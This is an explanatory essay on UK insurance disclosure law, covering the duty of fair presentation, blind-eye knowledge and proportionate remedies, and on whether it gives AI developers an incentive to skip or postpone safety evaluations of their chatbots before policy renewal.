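# Insurance disclosure duties and the incentive for AI companies not to know their risks

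## Why would a company choose not to know its own risks?

Insurance disclosure duties legally require applicants to tell the insurer what they know about the risk. An applicant who withholds something can lose the cover. Because the duty depends on what the applicant knows, a company may be able to disclose less by learning less about its own risks. When people or companies choose not to obtain or record information because having it would put them at a disadvantage, this is called strategic ignorance. It matters for artificial intelligence because much of what anyone knows about the dangers of an AI system comes from tests that its maker can choose not to run.

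In a hypothetical but plausible case, a company's liability insurance runs out in six weeks. The company is a developer because it built the AI model behind a popular chatbot. (A business that uses a model in its own product or service, such as a bank with an automated help desk, is a deployer, and some companies are both.) The developer's safety staff suspect that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, but nobody has measured this. They have designed an evaluation, which is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Testers will play users in despair, keep each conversation going for hundreds of messages, and count how often the model helps the user to harm themselves. Part of the work is red teaming, the kind of evaluation in which testers try to make the system fail.

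Insurers have reason to worry about lawsuits against AI companies. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a case in which a mother alleges that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs that same week. These are allegations, but an insurer has to pay for lawyers even when a claim is unproven.

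If the model fails the test, the engineers can repair it before it hurts more people, and the company will face fewer claims. If it passes, the company can show its insurer the result. But a failure also gives the company a fact that the insurer would want to know, six weeks before the company has to describe itself to the insurer. The insurer may then raise the price, exclude claims about self-harm or decline to renew. Economists call this classification risk, the risk that a test result moves the insured into a more expensive class or makes it uninsurable.

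Suppose, using invented figures, that the company pays a premium of $2 million a year and the test has a one-in-three chance of going badly. A bad result would raise the premium to $5 million, and a good result would earn no discount. Running the test before renewal then adds $1 million to the expected premium. The repair might prevent far more than $1 million in claims, but the insurer would have paid most of those claims while the policy was in force, so it gets much of the saving. Waiting until the new policy has begun looks cheaper, at least to whoever manages the insurance budget. In the meantime, users are exposed to any fault the test would have found.

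### What an underwriter can see

Liability insurance pays when someone sues the policyholder. In return for a premium, the insurer covers damages, settlements and usually legal costs, up to a limit set in the policy. Policies commonly last a year, so the company has to apply again every year. Each time, the insurer underwrites the policy, which means it assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it and at what price.

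Underwriters can use decades of claims to price fire or car insurance. AI has no such record, and it changes so quickly that last year's losses are a poor guide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that insurers conduct or require evaluations and red teaming, and use the scores to set prices. The market does not yet work this way. The paper cites a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that underwriters are guessing.

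According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. Some underwriters, such as those at Beazley, now make cover conditional on answers to structured questions about AI governance, but they still have to rely on the person who fills in the questionnaire. Cyber insurers had the same trouble with long annual forms and have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout, who works for a start-up that provides AI insurance, adds that testers can stress-test a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear power station. If that is right, a developer that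 does not know how its chatbot treats suicidal users can seldom claim that it had no way to find out.

The renewal in the example would also come at a time when insurers are wary of AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. American state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. A developer with bad news to disclose could therefore face an exclusion as well as a higher price, because its insurer may already have the wording ready.

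### Adverse selection and the case for disclosure

Insurance law requires applicants to disclose information about their risks, although in most commercial bargains each side looks after itself. The usual economic justification is adverse selection, the tendency of higher-risk applicants to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from lower-risk ones.

An insurer might be asked to cover ten AI developers, five with expected claims of $1 million a year and five with expected claims of $3 million. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to charge each at least the average, $2 million. If the developers know which group they are in, that price is a bargain for the dangerous five and a bad deal for the careful five, some of whom will buy less cover or none. The remaining customers are then riskier on average, so the premium has to rise and more of the careful developers leave. Eventually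 the insurer may be charging close to $3 million and covering mostly dangerous companies. If developers have a duty to disclose what they know, the insurer can charge the careful ones $1 million and keep them.

The problem in this example arises because the developers know more about their own risks than the insurer does. If none of the ten developers knew which group it belonged to, all of them could sensibly pay $2 million and the insurer would break even. A disclosure duty closes the gap by requiring applicants to share what they know. An applicant can also narrow the gap by not investigating its risks, so that it knows little more than the insurer. The insurer may break even either way, but a developer that has not investigated cannot fix problems it does not know about.

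Strategic ignorance does not completely close the information gap between a company and its insurer. A company that puts off a test because it expects a bad result has a suspicion that the insurer does not know about. Companies with the worst suspicions have the most reason to avoid testing, so adverse selection can return in a weaker form, based on suspicions rather than test results.

### The governor's letters: Carter v Boehm

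Lord Mansfield, the English chief justice, set out the case for disclosure in 1766, long before economists had a name for adverse selection. He did so in *Carter v Boehm*, a King's Bench case about an insurance dispute over a trading post in Sumatra. The insured man had investigated his risk and written down what he found.

Roger Carter governed Fort Marlborough for the East India Company and kept a private stock of goods there. According to *Carter v Boehm*, the historian Pearson's article on the background to the case, Carter received a letter in August 1759 about a French plan, since abandoned, to attack the fort. He ordered a report on its supplies and defences. In September he and a colleague wrote to the Company's secret committee in London that the fort could not hold out against the French. He sent a request on the same ship for his brother George to insure him against the fort's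 capture. (The law report swaps the brothers' names.)

Carter's brother did not receive the letter until mid-April 1760. The French had taken the fort earlier that month, but news from Sumatra took at least six months to reach London. On 9 May Charles Boehm, a merchant and a director of the Bank of England, signed a policy for £10,000 at a premium of £400, more than Carter's annual salary. Boehm later refused to pay the claim, arguing that Carter had concealed the fort's weakness and the likelihood of an attack. His main evidence was Carter's own letters.

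Mansfield began with a principle that favoured insurers. The facts that determine the risk, he said, "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", and the underwriter has to trust what the insured tells him. If the insured keeps a fact back, the underwriter is running a different risk from the one he agreed to. In the judgment, reprinted in the casebook *The History of Insurance*, Mansfield said the policy was void even if the insured had kept silent by mistake and meant no fraud. Lawyers call this avoidance, which means treating the contract as if it had never existed.

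Boehm still lost. Mansfield held that the insured need not mention what the underwriter already knows or ought to know. He found that anyone acquainted with Indian affairs knew the state of the fort, and that Boehm could judge the chances of a French attack better from London than Carter could from Sumatra (Tilley, 2016, *French attack heralds hallmark of British law*). Boehm had signed "without asking a question", and could not complain afterwards about Carter's silence. Mansfield also gave Carter credit for telling the Company everything he knew or suspected. Pearson thinks the ruling was very likely meant to push underwriters to inform themselves, though he allows that Mansfield may have given too little weight to the intelligence Carter had received.

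Two parts of this reasoning bear on the developer. Mansfield dismissed Carter's fear of a French visit as "mere speculation", and Carter's counsel had argued that an insured man owes the underwriter facts and not his ideas about them. By that standard the safety staff's unease about long conversations looks like Carter's fear. A measured failure rate would be a fact. Running the evaluation turns something the company could perhaps have kept to itself into something it must pass on, and this is the incentive in its simplest form. (Modern law is less kind to people who suspect something and decline to check.)

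Carter also did not have to disclose what the underwriter could have found out for himself, and everyone in the trade knew about Fort Marlborough. Similarly, any underwriter who reads a newspaper now knows that families are suing over chatbots and suicide. But the figure for how often a particular model fails would be in the developer's own files, and this exception would be of little help to a company that did not disclose it.

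### Four kinds of silence

People who say that a company "hid" a danger from its insurer may mean any of four things, and confusing them leads to errors in the argument.

The company may not have tested at all. In the example, a manager postpones the evaluation until the quarter after renewal, so when the company applies for cover, nobody knows how the model behaves in long conversations.

A company may have tested its AI system without recording the results. For example, an engineer might try thirty conversations, see several alarming replies, and mention them to a colleague over lunch. Two people would then know about the replies, but the company would have no log, figure or report that anyone could later give to an insurer or a court.

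The staff may also have recorded the result without telling senior managers. The safety team then has a full report, but the finance director who signs the insurance application has never heard of it and answers every question honestly. Trout describes a related practice in cyber insurance. After some breaches, lawyers supplied by the insurer have prevented outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The lawyers were worried about a lawsuit rather than the next renewal, but the policyholder still learned less from its own breach.

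Finally, the finance director may have read the report and left it out of the application. The company knows, and does not tell.

Only this last case is plainly a breach of a duty to disclose. The other three are forms of strategic ignorance if the motive was to avoid the consequences of knowing. That motive is hard to prove, since companies also skip tests because they are short of staff, and reports often go unread in large organisations. A finance director's ignorance does not by itself protect a company. According to the official notes to the UK's *Insurance Act 2015* (2015), business policyholders must in effect make a reasonable search of the information available to them. This duty is far more likely to cover a report on file than a test that nobody ran.

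The order of seriousness is different for the people who use the chatbot. An unread report at least means that some engineers know about the fault and may fix it. A test that was never run helps nobody, and it is also the hardest of the four for an insurer to object to. A disclosure rule that penalised poor record-keeping but not a failure to test could push companies towards not testing, which is worse for users.

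### A question that evidence could answer

If a duty to tell insurers what they know leads companies to find out less about their own risks, we would expect them to run more evaluations of the most worrying behaviours in the weeks after renewal and fewer before it. They should also share more findings in conversation and fewer in written reports. Companies that depend on outside insurers should investigate less than similar companies that carry their own losses, and they should investigate more where the law protects the results or insurers reward them.

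Each of these patterns could have another cause. Testing costs money and delays launches, and plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal documents whether or not the company is insured. Evidence that AI companies avoid looking for risks would not by itself show that insurance law is the reason.

How much a company depends on its insurance also matters. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at roughly $300 million, and specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million, while CSIS puts the litigation exposure in the billions. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. The company added, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), that no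 single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Only a modest part of such a large developer's exposure depends on what it tells an underwriter. A small deployer may have much more at stake, because business customers routinely refuse to deal with a supplier that cannot prove it is insured.

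## What must a company tell its insurer under UK law?

A business that buys insurance in the UK must give the insurer a fair account of the risk before they make the contract. This is called the duty of fair presentation. The rules are in Part 2 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, which came into force in August 2016 and replaced provisions from 1906. They apply to every business policy, while consumers have a separate, gentler regime. Each renewal counts as a new contract, so the developer with six weeks left on its policy will have to make a fair presentation again when it renews. If it only wanted to change the policy mid-year, perhaps to add a new product, it would have to disclose only the changes in risk relevant to that change.

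Foreign companies can also owe this duty. According to ICLR's law report *Delos Shipholding SA and others v Allianz Global Corporate and Specialty SE* (2025), English law governed the policy in a dispute over a Greek group's ship that Indonesia had detained. An American AI developer that buys cover in London on similar terms would owe the same duty.

### What a fair presentation contains

Section 3 has three requirements. The company must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer in deciding whether to take the risk and on what terms. The disclosure must also be reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer. Finally, the company's statements of fact must be substantially correct, while its statements of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith.

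The clarity requirement is meant to prevent "data dumps". An evaluation of long conversations might produce thousands of transcripts, and a developer that gave the underwriter all of them without pointing out the six worst would not be making a fair presentation. The Act grew out of a 2014 joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law reform bodies. They did not object to large volumes of material as long as the company organised and signposted it. Any summary the company supplies must be fair, because the underwriter may assume that the files it summarises contain nothing unusual.

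The difference between fact and belief matters to a company that has not tested its product. Courts tend to treat a statement as one of fact if the policyholder knew the truth or should have known it, and otherwise as one of belief. The Law Commissions cited two nineteenth-century cases in which a broker's statement about a ship's position was only a belief, because he could not have known where the ship was. Their example of a statement of fact was that a property had fire hydrants. It was one of fact even with the words "we have been informed", because the insured should have known whether the hydrants existed. A developer that writes "our model does not encourage self-harm in long conversations" without having checked may be stating a belief. Good faith does not strictly require reasonable grounds, though having none may suggest that the belief was not honest. A manager who had heard the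 safety staff's worries would have trouble making that statement in good faith.

A company that does not disclose everything can still comply if it says enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. The Commissions imagined a company that describes itself as a maker of "valves". The valves go into petrochemical plants, where one fails and causes a massive explosion. The word "valves" would not have put the insurer on notice, and it is arguable whether "specialist valves" would have. A list of the company's three main customers, all in petrochemicals, would have been enough.

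The developer could perhaps meet this standard with one sentence telling the insurer that its staff are worried about very long conversations and have not yet tested them. But the Commissions saw this route as a fallback for companies that had tried to disclose properly. They expected courts to give little help to a company that only hinted at a problem and hoped the insurer would miss it, and quoted Lord Justice Rix's warning that "little if anything can make up for non-disclosure of the unusual or special".

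A company that discloses more can still end up paying a higher premium. The Law Commissions received examples in which several brokers presented the same risk to insurers and the worst presentation got the lowest quote. The old law, which then applied, let an insurer accept a poor presentation and ask questions only after a claim. One aim of the reform was to make insurers ask earlier.

### What the company may leave out

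Section 3(5) lists things that a company need not volunteer. The first is anything that diminishes the risk, so the developer does not have to mention the tests its model passed, although it will usually want to. It also does not have to tell the insurer what the insurer already knows or ought to know. Under section 5, that means what the underwriters know, what their colleagues should have passed on to them, and what is readily available in the insurer's records.

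The law also presumes that insurers know what is common knowledge and what an insurer offering that type of insurance would reasonably be expected to know about the customer's field. This is the modern version of Mansfield's view that anyone acquainted with Indian affairs knew the state of Fort Marlborough. According to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer may reasonably limit its understanding of an industry to matters relevant to the type of insurance it sells.

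The law firm Browne Jacobson argues in *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?*, a commentary on underwriting software, that insurers could come to be presumed to know more. It reasons that if standard tools routinely search news, company filings and social media, an insurer may not be able to plead ignorance of what they would have found. No court has yet considered this. If a court agreed, a developer that published its evaluations would have less to fear from leaving one of them off the application form.

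None of these exceptions applies once the insurer asks about the matter, and none of them excuses a false answer.

The last item on the list is information that the insurer waives, which it can do without meaning to. In *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva*, a dental practice in Leeds claimed on its policy after a fire in June 2021. (Aviva had insured the building's owner and had already settled.) The practice's insurer, Zurich, tried to avoid the policy, partly because the practice had not mentioned three companies that had gone into liquidation. Two had been partners in the business that used to run the practice, and the third had once owned the building. Zurich's form had asked whether "you or any partners, directors or family members involved in the business" had been declared insolvent, and the practice had answered no.

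In *Clarendon Dental Spa LLP & Anor v Aviva Insurance Limited & Anor*, Quest (2025), sitting as a deputy High Court judge, decided that Zurich's question about insolvency covered only the company and its current directors. If a question has two reasonable meanings, the insurer cannot complain about an answer that is true on one of them. The practice still had a general duty to volunteer material facts, and Zurich's form included a prominent reminder of it. But the judge found that Zurich had waived disclosure of anyone else's insolvency by asking about the company and its current directors, as Simmons & Simmons' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026) explains. In *Waiver of disclosure under the Insurance Act 2015*, Fraser (2025), who was one of the barristers for the practice, places the ruling in a line of cases that began with *Doheny v New India* in 2005.

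A questionnaire about AI could go wrong in the same way. If a form asks for completed evaluations in which the model gave seriously harmful answers, the developer might reasonably infer that the insurer is not interested in unfinished tests, minor failures or the worries of the developer's staff. Precise questions meant to draw out more information could therefore reduce what the developer has to disclose.

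### Whose knowledge counts

The Act treats a company as knowing what its senior management or the people who arrange its insurance know. Senior management means those who play significant roles in decisions about how to manage or organise the company's activities.

The Law Commissions defined senior management with the board or its equivalent in mind, and deliberately left out regional and middle managers. The Lloyd's Market Association worried that this was too narrow, and the government amended the official notes to say that senior management can extend beyond the board. It would probably include a head of safety with the power to stop a launch, but not an ordinary red-teamer.

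The people who arrange the insurance can be junior. They include the risk manager, the individual broker and, according to the notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, any employee who helps collect data. If the finance director asks a safety engineer to help with the technical part of the form, whatever the engineer knows about the risk arguably counts as the company's knowledge. A company that wanted to know as little as possible would therefore keep its engineers away from the form.

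These are default rules, and the parties can agree on others. Airmic, an association of corporate insurance buyers, told the Commissions that one of its members had persuaded an insurer to count only "knowledge residing in the insurance department". An insurer worried about AI could instead use the contract to add the head of red teaming to the people whose knowledge counts.

In July 2025, the Court of Appeal considered who counts as senior management in *Delos Shipholding*. Insurance Law Monthly's *Marine insurance* describes the decision as the first detailed appellate treatment of "knowledge" under the Act. The ship was detained after anchoring in Indonesian waters without permission, and it was held for so long that the owners claimed for a total loss. The insurers refused to pay, partly because nobody had told them about criminal charges against the sole director of the company that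 owned the ship. Three months before the policy was renewed, prosecutors had accused the director, a Greek maritime lawyer, of involvement in organised crime and drug trafficking. He denied the charges, and the authorities have since dropped them.

The insurers lost. In the judgment, available from the National Archives, the court held that the lawyer was not part of the company's senior management, even though he was its only director. Directors usually count as senior management because they usually make decisions, but he made none and signed what he was told to sign by the family that ran the company. Neither the family nor the group's insurance manager had heard about the charges.

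Simmons & Simmons warns that businesses could set up companies in a way that keeps knowledge from their insurers. For instance, a developer might leave all its red teaming to a separate company whose staff report only to middle managers. Whether that would work depends on how thoroughly the law requires the developer to search for the staff's findings.

### Does a reasonable search include running a test?

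Section 4(6) makes a company responsible for more than its managers know. It ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it should have turned up, whether that information is held inside the organisation or by someone else. The Law Commissions expected the search to cover computer records, what employees know and, in some circumstances, outside lawyers, technical advisers and suppliers. A company with five thousand employees has to search more thoroughly than one with five. For an AI developer, the search would presumably include evaluation reports, incident logs and the files of any outside red-teamers. A deployer such as a bank might have to ask the developer what it knows about the model.

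The search an insured must make has limits. Cowie (2024) reports in *The duty of fair presentation in action* that the trial judge in *Delos* asked what "a reasonable, prudent insured in that class" would have done. She decided that nobody needed to ask the lawyer whether he knew of anything that might affect the risk, because he had nothing to do with running the ship and the question would have seemed pointless. The Court of Appeal agreed, and thought it relevant that there was no evidence of other Greek shipping groups asking their nominee directors such questions.

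This reasoning could help either side in a dispute about AI. Unlike that director, red-teamers have the job of finding dangers, so there is good reason to ask them. But if AI companies generally renew their insurance without consulting their safety teams, a developer that did the same could cite that practice in its defence.

On the most natural reading of section 4(6), the developer does not have to run a test that nobody has run. A result that nobody has produced is not "information available" to anyone, and section 4(7) refers to information "held" by the company or by others. The official notes mention enquiries of staff and agents. The Law Commissions wrote of collating information, searching records and consulting advisers. Their explanation of "available" did not suggest that a company might have to inspect, survey or experiment.

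There is also an argument of principle for this reading. The 1997 edition of *Arnould*, the leading textbook on marine insurance, pointed out that people buy insurance partly to protect themselves against their own negligence. If a business had to know everything that a prudent business would know, only prudent businesses would be safely insured. (The next edition accepted a more objective standard, and so did the Commissions, but for how thoroughly a company must search.)

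An insurer could reply that section 4(6) is broad, since it allows for a search by enquiries "or by any other means". The owner of a building can find out whether it has fire hydrants by looking, and a court would expect him to know. Typing a few hundred messages into one's own chatbot is fairly similar, particularly if it takes an afternoon. This argument has some force for simple checks, but it is much weaker for an evaluation that takes weeks to design and whose results need interpretation, because the duty to disclose would then become a duty to do research.

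The insurer may do better to look at the developer's own records. If the chatbot is already on the market and the developer keeps logs, some users in despair have probably exchanged hundreds of messages with it, and the logs contain evidence of how it behaved. Those logs are information held within the organisation. A court might well think it unreasonable to expect the developer to search millions of private conversations before every renewal. But a developer that already uses software to scan its logs for abuse would struggle to argue that they were unavailable.

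The narrow reading is the better one, but it is not settled. In *Delos*, one man already knew the fact at issue, so the court did not need to consider whether a company must create new information. The court also left open what happens when a company asks all the right questions but an employee fails to give an answer he reasonably should have given. The judgment (National Archives) notes that on a strictly objective reading the company could lose its cover anyway, which might be unfair. *The Insurance Act 2015* (Fearnhead, 2025), a review of the Act's first ten years, found few court cases. Many commercial disputes now go to confidential arbitration, so an arbitrator may already have ruled on the question without the rest of the market finding out.

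### Blind-eye knowledge

Companies that suspect something and decide not to check are in a worse position, because under section 6(1) a person's knowledge includes matters they suspected and would have known about "but for deliberately refraining from confirming them or enquiring about them". Lawyers call this blind-eye knowledge.

Blind-eye knowledge requires a suspicion "that certain facts may exist" and a decision not to take any step to confirm them. The usual definition comes from Lord Scott's speech in *The Star Sea*, a marine insurance case that the House of Lords decided in 2001. The Law Commissions relied on it when they recommended putting the rule into the Act. Lord Denning had earlier written of "turning a blind eye" in *The Eurysthenes*, a 1977 shipping case, and called it far more blameworthy than mere negligence. The name refers to Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his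 blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there.

The rule on blind-eye knowledge only partly addresses strategic ignorance. It applies only to individuals in senior management and those who arrange the company's insurance. If a few engineers suspect that the safeguards weaken in long conversations, and a middle manager postpones the test, nobody whose knowledge counts has turned a blind eye. The suspicion must also concern particular facts. A chief executive who feels that any large AI model might do something terrible one day does not have blind-eye knowledge of a fault in the company's own model.

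The insurer also has to show that the person would have learned the truth by checking, which is easier with a ship's hull than with a chatbot. If the model helps the user to self-harm in one long conversation out of 5,000, the postponed evaluation of 200 conversations would have had only about a 4 percent chance of catching the fault.

The Commissions had in mind people who avoid information for fear that it will confirm their suspicions, but the Act requires only that a person "deliberately" refrained from confirming a suspicion or enquiring about it. A manager who delays a test because the testers are busy has acted deliberately, but not in order to remain ignorant. A court would probably look for evidence connecting the suspicion to the delay, such as an email suggesting that the test should wait until after the insurance renewal.

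### Materiality, and whether a missing test is material

A company has to disclose only material circumstances, but the threshold is low. Under section 7(3), a circumstance is material if it would influence a hypothetical prudent insurer, so an engineer's honest opinion that an odd result is just noise does not settle whether it is material. In 2007 the Law Commissions proposed asking instead what a reasonable policyholder would think relevant, but they dropped the idea after critics called it uncertain. The definition of "circumstance" in section 7 also includes any communication the company has received, such as an email from a worried tester.

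Section 7(4) gives three examples of what may be material: unusual facts about the risk, particular concerns that led the company to seek cover, and anything that people in that market would generally expect a fair presentation to deal with. If the developer wants more cover this year because of concerns its safety staff have raised, those concerns fall under the second example.

In *Berkshire Assets v AXA*, a 2021 High Court case, a company had renewed its construction insurance without mentioning that one of its directors faced criminal charges in Malaysia. The prosecution was dropped after the policy began, according to K&L Gates' *Breach of Duty of Fair Presentation under the Insurance Act 2015*, and Fearnhead says the charges had nothing to do with the director's role at the company. The court still found them material and allowed AXA to avoid the policy, because AXA would have declined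 the risk had it known. Simmons & Simmons' *Fair presentation of risks* (2021) concludes that courts judge materiality at the time the insurer takes on the risk, regardless of later events.

The court in *Berkshire* also confirmed that facts which merely raise doubts about the risk can be material. They need not be decisive, as long as a prudent insurer would want to take them into account. In the earlier case of *Brotherton*, the Court of Appeal thought it self-evident that rumours and allegations might affect an underwriter. The law now gives such doubts more weight than Mansfield did when he dismissed Carter's fears as "mere speculation". However, the best-known recent cases concern the criminal charges and insolvencies of directors, so applying them to the results of an AI evaluation is an extrapolation.

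If doubts can be material, the absence of a test might be material too. The company can hardly claim not to know about the omission, since the managers who postponed the evaluation know that nobody has run it. A prudent insurer's view of the omission would depend largely on what other developers do. If every serious developer tests its chatbot in long conversations, one that does not is unusual and should probably disclose that. The developer can stay silent if hardly any others run such tests, because the insurer ought to know that about the industry. In a new field where practice varies from company to company, nobody can be sure whether the omission must be disclosed.

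The Law Commissions hoped that insurers, brokers and policyholders would write protocols for what a presentation in each field should include. Under an AI protocol, a developer could have to list the dangerous behaviours it has tested for and those it has not. If a developer following such a protocol left out the untested behaviours, this would suggest that its presentation was not fair.

This has limits for a company that has skipped one test among hundreds, because no developer can list everything it has not tried.

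### Five findings

Suppose the developer does run the evaluation, and in 12 of 200 long conversations the model helps the user to self-harm. The report goes to the head of safety. The company must disclose this result clearly. Even if the head of safety is not in senior management, a reasonable search would find a formal report on the company's central safety problem. Fixing the fault before renewal would reduce the risk but would not necessarily make the result immaterial. Users harmed before the fix may still sue, and an insurer might wonder what else the developer had missed.

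An ambiguous result is not much safer to withhold than a clear one. Perhaps 2 of the 200 conversations are alarming, and the testers disagree about whether the model was encouraging the user or clumsily expressing sympathy. After *Berkshire*, the company should assume that this is material, because it raises a doubt that a prudent insurer would want to know about. The company can add that its engineers think the result is harmless. It could also run more conversations to try to resolve the doubt, and it would not be much worse off if the result remained ambiguous.

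Suppose a red-teamer gets a disturbing reply during a long conversation and writes a note about it in the team's shared folder without telling a manager. The company does not have actual knowledge of the note, because red-teamers are neither senior managers nor responsible for the insurance. But the note is information held within the organisation, and asking the red team what it has found seems an obvious part of a reasonable search. According to the notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the search would not be expected to extract a confession of negligence from an employee. But it may well extend to what is known by someone whose job is to report such things, as a red-teamer's seems to be. The company would probably have to disclose the reply even if the red-teamer had never written it down, since the search covers employees' memories too, though an insurer would find that much harder to prove.

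The Act's treatment of an unchecked suspicion depends on who has it. If the chief executive suspects that the safeguards fail in long conversations and puts off the test to avoid finding out, and they do fail, section 6(1) treats the company as knowing about the failure. If only the safety staff have the suspicion, section 6(1) does not apply. Their concern is still a fact about the company, though, and enquiries before renewal might well reveal it. A prudent insurer would have reason for doubt if it learned that specialists were worried enough to design an evaluation. The developer may therefore have to disclose the concern, even though it has no duty to resolve it.

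If nobody at the developer ever considered running a test, there is no result to find and no suspicion that anyone could have deliberately avoided confirming. The developer then has nothing to disclose, unless such testing is so common that its absence is remarkable. This is fair when no one could have foreseen the danger. But a developer that employs nobody to think about such dangers is in the same position, and it is more likely to keep its cover than a competitor whose safety team records its concerns.

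The insurer can ask directly whether the developer has tested its model in conversations of more than a hundred messages. The developer must then answer truthfully, even if it would otherwise have been entitled to leave that information out. In *Clarendon*, Zurich pointed out that a policyholder who was unsure could always answer "unknown". That would be an honest answer from an AI developer, and a prudent insurer would then know what to ask next.

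## What happens to cover when a risk was withheld?

An AI developer that leaves a bad test result out of its insurance application does not automatically lose its cover. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, which is much less harsh than the older law, the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done with the information and on whether the developer knew or cared that it was in breach.

### All or nothing under the 1906 Act

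Under the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, if a policyholder failed to disclose a material circumstance, or told the insurer something material that was untrue, the insurer's only remedy was to avoid the contract. It could then refuse every claim under the policy, although it usually had to return the premium unless there had been fraud. The courts applied the same principles to other kinds of insurance.

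An insurer could avoid the whole policy whether the policyholder had lied or forgotten. A company that would have paid 5 percent more after full disclosure could therefore lose all its cover. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2014) argued that this distorted disputes in both directions. Policyholders accepted low settlements because they feared losing everything, while judges were reluctant to allow such a severe remedy and sometimes found a reason to make insurers pay in full. In a 2010 survey of Airmic's members, which the paper cites, 31 percent said that someone had raised non-disclosure against them in the previous five years. Only 5 percent had been involved in litigation about it, so most of these arguments probably took place in private, where the threat of avoidance was most useful to insurers.

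### Would the insurer have acted differently?

The House of Lords limited the remedy in 1994. Pan Atlantic, an insurer, had bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from Pine Top. It reported its 1981 claims as $235,768 when the true figure was $468,168, and it left out a $25,000 claim from 1980, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Pan Atlantic Insurance Co Ltd v Pine Top Insurance Co* (1994). The judges held that an insurer can avoid a contract over a material fact only if that fact made a difference to its own underwriter, a requirement lawyers call inducement. Lord Mustill noted that in the general law even a fraudulent statement lets the other side avoid a contract only if it induced that contract, according to the case summary *Pan Atlantic Insurance Co Ltd and Another v Pine Top Insurance Co* (1994).

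Section 8 of the 2015 Act now contains this rule, giving the insurer a remedy only if it shows that, but for the breach, it would have refused the contract or agreed to it only on different terms. Inducement therefore depends on the actual insurer rather than the hypothetical prudent insurer used to judge materiality. If a company withheld a failed evaluation that would have worried most underwriters, but its own insurer would have charged the same premium anyway, the insurer has to pay the claim in full.

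Courts do not presume that a non-disclosure induced the insurer to agree to the policy on its terms, although they can infer this from the facts. Simmons & Simmons advise insurers to keep records of the risks they accept and how they price them, because the underwriters will have to give evidence. An insurer lost a 2022 appeal under the similar Act for consumers because it had offered no evidence that it would have refused to insure the customer on any terms. The judge would not send the case back to let the insurer try again, according to Parklane Plowden's *Six-Figure Indemnity Secured for Novel Appeal on Interpretation of Consumer Insurance Act* (2022).

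Insurers of AI companies may find it hard to prove what they would have done had they known about a risk, because they have no table of rates for a chatbot that helps users to self-harm in 6 percent of long conversations. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission accepted that the parties would argue about this for unusual risks. An insurer may find it easier to prove that it would have excluded the behaviour, particularly if it was already using an AI exclusion for other customers.

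The developer can also give its own account of what would have happened if it had disclosed the risk. In *Drake v Provident*, a 2003 motor insurance case, the Court of Appeal considered whether disclosure of the policyholder's speeding conviction would have led the parties to discuss an earlier accident, and the insurer to reclassify that accident as not the driver's fault. A developer might similarly argue that, had it disclosed a failed evaluation, it would also have explained how its engineers had fixed the fault, and the insurer would then have charged little or nothing extra.

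### Deliberate and reckless breaches

If the insurer proves inducement, its remedy depends on the policyholder's state of mind. A breach is deliberate or reckless if the policyholder knew it was breaching the duty of fair presentation, or did not care whether it was. The insurer can then avoid the contract, refuse all claims and keep the premium, even if it would have covered the risk for a slightly higher price.

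The insurer has to prove this as well. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission avoided the word "fraudulent" because many insurers associated it with the criminal standard of proof and thought they could rarely meet it. The Commissions' examples of a deliberate breach included keeping quiet about a fact known to be material, burying it in a mass of documents, and lying in answer to a question.

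Recklessness is harder to define. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) treat it as worse than carelessness, and the Commissions described it as perhaps "an almost complete disregard for the quality of the presentation". They thought it might be reckless to answer a question without trying to check the facts. A finance director who writes "no known safety problems" without asking the safety team therefore risks losing the whole policy. Asking the team but overlooking one report among hundreds would probably be no more than careless.

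All other breaches fall into a single category, so a business that made an innocent mistake faces the same remedies as a careless one.

### Proportionate reduction

For these other breaches, Schedule 1 to the Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, tries to put the insurer in the position it would have been in after a fair presentation. If it would have refused the risk altogether, it can avoid the contract but must return the premium. If it would have insisted on different terms, such as an exclusion, it can treat the policy as if it had always contained them. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim using this formula:

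**share of claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged**

Suppose a developer paid £200,000 for its policy, but the insurer would have charged £320,000 had it seen a failed evaluation. The developer has paid 62.5 percent of that higher premium, so the insurer owes 62.5 percent of each claim. It pays £6.25 million on a £10 million loss. The developer must cover the remaining £3.75 million, and if it cannot, the people it harmed may not be fully compensated.

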